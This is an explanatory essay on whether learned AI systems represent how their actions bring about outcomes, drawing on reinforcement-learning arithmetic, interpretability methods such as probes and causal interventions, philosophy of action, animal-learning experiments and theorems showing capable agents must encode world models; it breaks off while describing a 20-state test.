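# Whether learned AI systems know how their actions bring about outcomes

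## How training produces behaviour that nobody designed

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input (a camera image, a board position, a stretch of text) into an output such as a motor command, a move or the next word. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its internal units affect one another. Engineers set up a training process that automatically adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does well at some task. Networks trained this way play board games, control robots and write software. In each case the network picks actions that tend to bring about a particular result, although nobody wrote down how it should pick them.

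Someone who turns a key in a lock normally knows that turning the key opens the door. A network that reliably produces the right action may hold similar information about how its actions lead to outcomes, or it may have only well-tuned habits from training. The difference shows when circumstances change, because a system acting from habit would keep turning the same key after someone had replaced the lock. It also matters to anyone who asks a system why it did something and wants to rely on the answer.

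### From reward to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does is its policy. For a tiny problem the policy can be a table. In modern systems it is a neural network, which gives each available action a score, or preference. A fixed formula then turns the preferences into probabilities. With two actions, A and B, and preferences $H(A)$ and $H(B)$, the probability of choosing A is

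$$P(A) = \frac{e^{H(A)}}{e^{H(A)} + e^{H(B)}}$$

Suppose both preferences start at zero, so that each action has a probability of 0.5. The system tries A once and receives a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, a standard way of learning from reward, then raises the preference for the action tried and lowers the other by the same amount. That amount is the learning rate times the reward times the probability of the action not tried. With a learning rate of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the preference for A rises to +0.25 and the preference for B falls to −0.25. With these values, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.62. A second rewarded try of A would raise that to about 0.71.

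That calculation used only the action the system took, the probability of each action, the size of the reward and the learning rate. Action A might have opened a valve that filled a tank, where a float switch triggered the reward. Or A might have done nothing, and rain happened to fill the tank at that moment. The updates are +0.25 and −0.25 in both cases, because the calculation includes nothing about the valve, the tank or what would have happened if the system had chosen B.

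Repeated trials can partly separate the effect of the valve from that of the rain. If the reward comes regardless of the action, A and B earn it equally often, and over many trials the updates in each direction tend to cancel, whereas if the valve causes the reward, they accumulate. Training can therefore settle on actions that bring about the reward even though no step in the procedure describes how they do so.

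A neural network computes the preferences from the observation, through many layers of weights, instead of storing them as numbers. Each training step therefore adjusts many weights in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more probable. Language models get most of their early training from prediction error instead of reward. The network assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. The arithmetic is almost the same. If A and B were the only two words and A came next in the text, a step at the same learning rate would again move the preferences to +0.25 and −0.25.

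A trained network can still contain information about the consequences of its actions. A policy made of two numbers has no room for this information, but a network with billions of weights does. If internal predictions of what an action will lead to help increase reward, the same uninformative training steps can build them up. Finding out whether a particular network has such predictions requires examining it, because the training rule doesn't determine the answer.

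### What the designers can see

Designers choose a network's general layout, training data and objective, but not the mechanism that results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The companies that build the systems agree. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading laboratory had a team whose job was to work out what its own AI was doing.

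*On optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, stresses that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and to its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes one input. With enough patience, anyone could redo the arithmetic by hand and arrive at the same action. This would account for every step of the calculation but would hardly explain the choice, because the list of multiplications contains no statement such as "it went left because the right-hand door was locked". In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons appear to serve several functions at once, so a single weight has no meaning that anyone could look up.

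One of OpenAI's experiments illustrates what a readable mechanism looks like. Its researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a given task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part responsible consists of two neurons and a handful of channels. It detects the opening mark and classifies it as single or double, then locates that mark again at the end of the string and copies its type. This part still worked when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the part's few connections.

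That account of a learned behaviour is nearly complete, but it covers only the choice of a quotation mark. The accompanying technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that forcing more weights to zero makes a model less capable, and that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Anthropic studied a full-scale commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated in March 2025 that understanding what its tools showed took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The tools also captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

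Researchers can also misunderstand small networks. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic for combining symmetries. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Careful work on toy problems still produced incomplete explanations, which is a reason to treat any single account of a large network's mechanism as provisional.

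### Four things "knowing" can mean

A network may have information about what an action does even if its designers cannot say how it chose that action. Whether it "knows" depends on which of several meanings of the word we use, and the example of a car journey to a railway station can show how they differ.

A system is competent if it reliably gets the result, whatever goes on inside it. A driver who has memorised a string of turns and arrives every time is competent in this sense. A system has an encoded model if an investigator could in principle extract from it information about what its actions lead to, whether or not the system uses that information. A second driver follows the same memorised turns with an unopened road map in the glove compartment. The car and driver together hold an encoded model, because anyone who searched the car could recover the layout of the town from the map,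 even though the map has no effect on the steering.

A driver who steers by the map will take the other road if someone swaps the map overnight for a version that shows the bridge as closed. The map is then a used representation, which is an internal state that stands for a future action or its effect and that changes behaviour when someone changes it. In a network, this state is a pattern of activations. If a passenger asks about the detour and the driver correctly answers that the map shows the bridge as closed, the driver has reportable knowledge. This is information about its own choice that a system can state correctly because the state or process it describes is really there. A driver who gives the bridge as the reason only because people on that road usually do may happen to be right, but still isn't reporting what caused the turn.

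Drivers who find their way to a station by different means look alike to an observer, because they all arrive. Success at a task is evidence of competence, but without further assumptions it is evidence of little else. A system that uses a representation may still report it incorrectly, just as people who drive a familiar route while thinking about something else may misreport how they did it. Philosophical accounts of acting for a reason may require more than competence, the use of a representation or a correct report.

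### Built-in models and learned ones

In model-based reinforcement learning, designers give an AI system a component that predicts the consequences of actions. For a board game, they can supply the rules directly. In other cases, they can train a separate network to predict the next state of the environment from the present state and an action, which makes the network a world model in the full sense. The system can then plan by comparing the predicted consequences of possible courses of action and choosing among them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that nobody has to search for the model in such a system, because the designers decided where it would be and how it would learn.

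Model-free learning has no such component. In the two-action example, which was model-free, the system tried an action, received a reward and shifted its preferences. But the term describes only the training method, and a system trained this way may still learn something like a model. Li and colleagues cite evidence of map-like internal states in navigation systems trained without a built-in model, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found future moves encoded in the activations of a model-free network that plays a box-pushing game.

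Li and colleagues argue that good performance does not prove that a system has learned a model rather than a very good set of habits. A programmer could write a perfect predictor of noughts-and-crosses positions that looked up each sequence of moves in a table, and it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game. Their criterion instead concerns the network's internal activations. A network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images contains a model of the room if some simple function turns its activations into, say, the robot's position on a floor plan. The model counts as learned only if the position is harder to read from the raw camera image than from the activations. It counts as emergent only if the position is also harder to read from the network's output, since otherwise the task itself would have forced the information to be present.

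These conditions cover only the current state of the world, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A robot vacuum cleaner could meet them with a good estimate of its position and no information about where a left turn would take it.

### Reading activations and changing them

The simple function in that criterion is called a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activations at some layer, along with the correct answer to a question such as "is there a wall to the left?" They then train the probe to predict the answer from the activations alone. Probes are usually linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to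 extract.

A network's later layers may not use information that a probe can easily extract from its activations. Li and colleagues describe the simplest such case, in which the activations at some layer fall into two parts. One part contains a model of the world, but the later layers use only the other. In a network with thousands of activations per layer, it would not be very surprising if some weighted sum of them matched a simple feature of the world that the network never uses to guide its behaviour.

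Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe's success can mislead. The probe may rely on a correlate of the property, such as how common a word is when the property is its part of speech. If the probe is itself a powerful network, it may compute the answer on its own or fit noise. A standard precaution is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, called selectivity, gives some indication of how much comes from the network and how much from the probe. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a further problem for probes that try to predict a model's choice in advance. In a deterministic network the input determines the choice, so a probe may predict it merely by reconstructing the input. The sensible comparison is with a predictor that has only the input.

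None of these precautions shows that the network uses the information. For that, researchers need a causal intervention: they change or delete an internal state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. One form is deletion. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property defines a direction $w$ in the space of activations, and a researcher can remove from the activations $h$ whatever lies along it,

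$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and let the network carry on from there. Another is activation patching, which copies activations recorded on one input into a run on a different input. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to the activations, which they call steering.

A successful intervention can give a very clear result. Anthropic researchers asked their model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and found that it formed an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. No probe could have established that the model used its representation of Texas to reach the answer.

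Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two kinds of evidence in a single network. They trained a 12-layer image network to count black squares and bars on a blank grid until it made no mistakes. The network divides each picture into patches and computes separate activations for each patch. Huang and Chang took a picture with two objects and a copy with one of them missing, then transplanted the activations of single patches from one run to the other. In the middle layers, transplanting the object common to both pictures changed the network's answer from one to two, even though both pictures already contained that object. Probes could barely read the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes on object patches read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting the patches had no effect on the answer. Anyone relying on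 probes alone would have located the mechanism in the wrong layers. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, but the study used one network and very artificial images. With three or four objects, the transplants often recovered only part of the missing count.

The same gap appears in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, to classify statements as true or false. They had instructed the model to answer falsely. Using a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, they ranked the features by how heavily the probe relies on them, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13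 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features important only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent.

Those figures somewhat overstate the difference. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent. The shared features still had the larger effect, but most of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap is enough to show that a probe's heaviest weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

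Interventions also have weaknesses. If deleting a piece of information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route, so a null result does not prove that the network wasn't using the information. If deletion does change something, it may have damaged neighbouring information as well. A real effect can also account for only a small part of what the network does. Li and colleagues discuss a network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. Fixing it at one value made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at another made it write complaints. The neuron influences the mood of the review, but it does not determine the next character, and most of the mechanism for predicting characters is elsewhere in the network. It therefore helps to test claims about action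 by requiring a specific change in behaviour rather than any change. Taufeeque and colleagues scored their interventions on 10,000 moves and counted an intervention as successful only if it made the network take the particular alternative action that the altered activations represented.

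## What would count as knowing the means to an end

A causal intervention can show that a network's behaviour depends on an internal state representing an action's effect. This evidence does not settle whether the system knows what the action will bring about, because people disagree about what such knowledge requires. Philosophers of action have mostly written about adult humans, who can say what they are doing and why. Psychologists who study rats have had to find conditions that an animal can meet without speech. Some recent definitions of agency are general enough to apply to a thermostat.

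### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. A person writing on a blackboard knows what the words are without looking at the board, while an onlooker has to look. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, using a phrase from Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". The facts are supposed to fit practical knowledge, whereas ordinary knowledge has to fit the facts. If the writer's hand produces the wrong word, the mistake is therefore in the performance.

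Practical knowledge covers means as well as ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* retells Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. Each step is a means to the next. If someone asks why he is pumping water and he replies that he wasn't aware he was doing so, then he wasn't pumping water intentionally. The philosopher Will Small says that people acting intentionally know what they are doing, why they are doing it and how.

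To meet this condition, a robot's understanding of what it is doing, and what for, must guide its movements and supply its answer when someone asks why it is making them. A robot that concluded only from a film of its own arm that it was pumping water would not qualify. Some philosophers require less. Sarah Paul argues that people have special knowledge only of their intentions. They infer what they are doing from those intentions, quickly and without noticing, because they usually carry them out. A machine could do the same if it had access to its own intentions.

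Donald Davidson, Anscombe's main opponent, objected that people often act intentionally without knowing whether they are succeeding. Suppose a man presses hard on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He does not know, or even believe with any confidence, that the writing is reaching the last sheet. But if it is, Davidson argued, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Michael Thompson and other defenders of Anscombe reply that this depends on whether the man can try again. Normally he can check the stack and make more copies if some are illegible, so he does know that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know that this attempt will produce them all. If he has only one attempt, success depends too much on luck, and it is doubtful that he makes the ten copies intentionally.

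Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, use the baseball player Albert Pujols as an example of an agent who succeeds through skill but lacks knowledge. In 2003 he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, when the major-league average was about 26 per cent. Suppose that he means to get a hit, swings with great control and gets one. His rate is higher than other players' because of control, not luck, so he seems to have got the hit intentionally. Yet he could hardly have known while swinging that he was getting a hit, given how often the same kind of swing fails. Shepherd and Carter conclude that an action can be intentional even when the risk of failure is too high for knowledge. They find the same pattern in cracking an egg without spilling any, or shaving a rough patch of skin without drawing blood.

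A defender of Anscombe could deny that knowledge has to be safe from error in this way. Shepherd and Carter answer that rival theories of knowledge lead to the same conclusion. For instance, if knowledge requires a reliable ability to form true beliefs, the reliability needed is closer to 0.9 than to a batting average. Small proposes that people who act intentionally know that their success will be no accident and that they would fail only by accident. But when batters make an out, it is usually not because of an accident.

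Carlotta Pavese suggests, more promisingly, that the agent needs to know only that acting in a certain way is sufficiently likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter object with the example of a good but pessimistic basketball player who takes a shot with a 50 per cent chance of going in but estimates the chance at 25 per cent. They say she makes the shot intentionally, although her estimate is false. Their objection works only if 25 per cent is too low to count as sufficiently likely, and Pavese allows that threshold to vary with the task.

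The strong condition, that people must know they are doing whatever they do intentionally, now looks hard to defend. John Schwenkler accepts that it has exceptions but thinks they are rare, and that acting with knowledge remains the standard case. The examples of eggs and shaving suggest that the exceptions are not so rare. Davidson himself kept a weaker condition, that people must know what they are doing under at least one description. The man with the carbon paper knows at least that he is writing. Shepherd and Carter leave this weaker condition open. So a machine's poor predictions of its own success would not show that it acts without intention, though the machine might still have to know something about what it is doing.

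### Knowing how, and competence without comprehension

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. A witty person may know how to make jokes without being able to state any principles of joke-making. Ryle thought that skill could not in general consist in consulting facts before acting, because a person can also consult facts well or badly, for example by picking relevant or irrelevant ones. If consulting a fact well required first consulting another fact, the same would be true of that fact, and the person would never act.

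Ryle distinguished knowing how from habit, however reliable. Habit repeats the same performance, whereas a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark is ready for a slip and adjusts each step. On this view, a network that adjusted to circumstances could know how to reach a result without storing any statement about what its actions lead to. Other philosophers, including Jason Stanley, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, to know how to open a door is to know, of some way of opening it, that it is a way to open it. Skilled performance would then not be enough, and an investigator would have to find something in the network that serves as knowledge that a certain way of acting is a way to reach the result.

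Daniel Dennett used the term "competence without comprehension" for behaviour that works without any understanding of why it works. Termites build large, well-ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of one. The mound's shape works well because evolution selected the behaviour that produces it. A pocket calculator likewise adds correctly without understanding arithmetic. A trained network could be like the termites, since training keeps whatever earns reward, even if nothing in the weights represents why an action works.

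Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and he ranked creatures by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt only by evolution, Skinnerian ones by experience of reward, Popperian ones by planning, and Gregorian ones by learning from others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who use causal models to study AI systems, think that language models probably belong at the highest level, Gregorian, because they learn a great deal from human text and can learn more from a prompt. That judgement is based on where the models get their information, so it doesn't establish whether they also try out actions internally before taking them, as Popperian creatures do.

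### Belief and desire as causes

Davidson's theory of action starts from reasons instead of knowledge. A person acts for a reason when a desire for some result and a belief that the action will bring it about together cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why causation matters with the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He might also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. That desire and belief would make the visit just as reasonable, but they didn't cause it.

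A belief can also cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. A common remedy is to require that the belief guide the movement, so that he would have moved differently if the situation had called for it. Experimenters who alter a network's internal state face a similar difficulty, so they look for a specific change in behaviour rather than just any disturbance.

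### What rats did

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that experimenters can use to test whether an animal's action rests on a belief about what the action brings about and a desire for that outcome. They argued that an action calls for an explanation in terms of belief and desire only if there is evidence of both. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the causal link between action and outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome.

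Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of the link, which psychologists call contingency:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a food pellet follows a lever press with a probability of 0.6, and arrives with a probability of 0.1 in a similar stretch of time without a press. The contingency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so pressing makes a pellet much more likely. Now the experimenter adds free pellets until one arrives with a probability of 0.6 whether or not the rat presses. The contingency falls to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. But a pellet still follows a press as often as before, so a rat that tracked only this frequency would have no reason to stop pressing.

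Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion by giving an animal free food after it has learned to press a lever, so that pressing no longer makes food more likely. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of goal-directed behaviour, reports that animals then press less. However, they could also press less because the free food has made them less hungry. A marmoset experiment described in *Controlling one's world* controls for this by using two actions that earn different juices. It compares giving free juice of the kind an action earns, which destroys the contingency for that action, with giving free juice of the other kind, which leaves it intact. The marmosets responded less when the contingency was destroyed.

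Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of one reward, say the pellets. Next, the rat can press or pull, but neither action produces a reward. A rat whose behaviour is goal-directed presses the lever less but keeps pulling the chain. General tiredness or loss of appetite cannot explain this difference, because either would reduce both actions to a similar degree.

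The test gives no rewards because otherwise the rat could press, get an unwanted pellet and gradually learn to press less, even if it had no belief about what the lever does. Without rewards, it has never experienced a press followed by a pellet it didn't want. To press less, it has to combine what it learned earlier, that the lever brings pellets, with the new fact that it no longer wants them. Degradation is weaker evidence of such a belief when the animal keeps learning as the free food arrives.

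Some rats carry on pressing after devaluation. Psychologists call their behaviour habitual and explain it as a learned response to the sight of the lever, in which the outcome plays no role. The same rat can switch between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how actions can become habits with extended practice. Before the test, habitual and goal-directed rats may press in exactly the same way. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures* points out that an experimenter can safely tell them apart only afterwards, from how they behaved in the test.

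A machine would meet both criteria if it stored what an action leads to separately from what the outcome is worth, and could combine the two when either changed. A single score for each action is not enough, as Liljeholm illustrates with an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty. If one action brings food and another brings water, the two actions have the same value. They would also have the same value if each brought food or water at random. After a large meal, the animal in the first situation can switch to the action that brings water if it knows which one that is, but in the second situation switching is useless. Researchers have run versions of both tests on artificial systems, with the advantage that they can prevent any new learning.

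### Learning that depends on consequences

The philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, proposes that an agent produces outputs selectively in response to inputs because of a learning process, and that this process is sensitive to how outputs lead to later opportunities for reward. Reinforcement learning usually qualifies. Q-learning, a model-free method, shows how little the system needs to represent. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate in proportion to an error,

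$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Suppose a robot opens a door, for no reward, and then picks up a parcel in the next room, for a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. On the first run, opening the door produces no error, because the estimate for picking up the parcel is still zero. Picking up the parcel produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, opening the door produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The robot now prefers opening the door because of what comes after it, but it has stored only a number for that action, which doesn't record that the door leads to a parcel.

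Butlin counts such a robot as an agent but excludes image classifiers, because their answers do not affect which picture they see next. He also excludes the two-action learner, whose choices never change the situation it faces, and language models trained only to predict the next word of existing text, although reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could in principle give them what they lack. A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's every move would not be an agent either, even if the two behaved identically, because its training never depended on consequences. Minimal agency in this sense depends on a system's history, so an investigator could establish it without finding any information about consequences inside the system.

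Acting for reasons takes more. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search forward can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The algorithm R-Max, for example, learns one table of the situations that each action leads to and another of the rewards to expect in each situation. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of actions a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence. The first table plays much of the role of belief in Davidson's account, the second plays much of the role of desire, and together they cause the choice. If someone corrected the first table to show that the door led to an empty room, R-Max would immediately stop choosing the door, whereas the Q-learning robot would have to go through it several times first.

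### Adapting when actions work differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

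Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of only 0.25, the two chances are reversed, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left to end up on the right.

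An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each of these three variables, representing the rule that determines its value. The position's mechanism node contains the chance of slipping, the cheese's contains the chance of finding cheese on each side, and the choice's contains the mouse's policy. If changing the chance of slipping changes the policy, there is an arrow from the position's mechanism node to the choice's mechanism node.

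These arrows can also separate means from ends. Suppose an experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever it goes. Once the mouse has learned this, it no longer adapts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese affects nothing else in the diagram, yet the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is, which marks the cheese as the end. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies choices and goals, but they assume that every agent always makes the best possible choice, which real animals and networks don't do.

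The mouse learns about the ice over repeated trials. Most trained policies cannot learn this way, because their weights stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat and its design process adapt when taken together, as do a policy and its training. Under their definition, the training process is an agent and the trained policy generally is not. Butlin counts the same policy as an agent, because learning from consequences explains its actions even after the learning has stopped.

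The disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary of the system. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. When we ask what a trained network knows, the relevant frame excludes the training process. A network may have no information about doors even if it would have learned to open a different one had its designers retrained it. Some networks, however, adapt on their own with no change to their weights. For example, a language model may choose another action after reading in its prompt that a tool now works differently.

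### What each criterion needs

Only Anscombe's condition requires knowledge that the system can report, and the system must have that knowledge without observing what it does. Under the belief and desire criteria and Butlin's account of acting for reasons, the system must represent what an action leads to and use that representation, but it need not be able to report it. Competence is enough for Dennett, and for Ryle if it adjusts to circumstances. Butlin's minimal agency requires competence acquired through the right kind of learning.

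The definition in *Discovering Agents* also concerns only behaviour, but it requires a system to remain competent when the effects of its actions change. Whether a system could do this without an encoded model is a mathematical question. An encoded model that plays no part in choosing actions meets none of the criteria, so a probe that recovers information about consequences from a network's activations could not by itself show that the network meets any of them.

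## Theorems on what a capable policy must encode

Control theorists have long suspected that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which proves much less than their summary of it: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must always take the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed rule as a model, but the rule may assign the same action to every state. For example, if it is always best to leave a certain valve open, a valve stuck open is a good regulator and, by this standard, a model of the plumbing.

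In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that applies more widely. Whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from what it senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can see which action it picks for each goal can work out approximately what every action does in every situation.

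### Many goals, one policy

The theorem concerns an idealised environment called a controlled Markov process, which has a finite number of states and at least two actions. At each step the agent observes the exact state and acts, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here is a list of estimates of the transition probabilities. For a delivery robot, one entry might be a 0.7 probability that pushing a stiff door opens it.

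The agent receives a goal along with its observations and must use a single policy for every goal. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into a sequence, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a competent robot looks for the engineer. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

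Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate, $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. A low chance of success is therefore acceptable when no policy could do much better.

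Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate that an investigator can compute from the policy. Theorem 1 states that, for an agent that never chooses at random,

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, $P$ is 0.7. With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most the square root of 0.42/90, or about 0.07. At depth 1,001 it is at most about 0.02. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, whose chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible, the error at that depth is at most about 0.06. So an agent needs a lot of information about the environment to achieve long sequences of sub-goals, even unreliably.

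The bound is much less informative about rare outcomes. If a push breaks the door's hinge with a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without encoding that pushing ever breaks the hinge.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Engineers can use model-free training to produce a policy like this, but if they succeed, the policy will encode a model they never built in.

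### Recovering a probability from choices

To estimate how often a push opens the door, the investigator gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require the agent to go to the door and push it, and to do this ten times. The first goal is achieved if the door opens at most $k$ times, and the second if it opens more than $k$ times. The goals also require different first moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

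The agent cannot change how often a push works, so the best it can do is choose the more likely goal. If it makes ten pushes and each works with probability 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| $k$ | Opens at most $k$ times | Opens more than $k$ times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the investigator raises $k$ from zero, a perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" until $k$ reaches 7, then switches. The investigator subtracts one half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. Ten pushes correspond to a goal depth of 21, because the first move is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two more, the push and its outcome.

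If the failure rate is above zero, the agent may have more than one possible switching point. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse goal whenever that goal's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. A failure rate of 0.1 would make no difference here, because the worse goal's chance is always less than 90% of the better one's.

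The agent never has to push the door. The investigator reads only the agent's first move for each value of $k$, then does the same for every other combination of state, action and next state. The policy encodes the model in the sense that the investigator can compute the model from the policy alone.

A single push would reveal far less, because the agent's choice would show only whether the probability was above or below one half. Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely. It will push the door instead of pulling it whether pushing and pulling succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.4 and 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no bounds on any single transition probability. The same choices would also be perfect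 in an environment where all actions had the same effects, and there that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) traces the weakness of the good regulator theorem to the same source, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails once a goal requires several coordinated steps.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then gave them goals of various depths.

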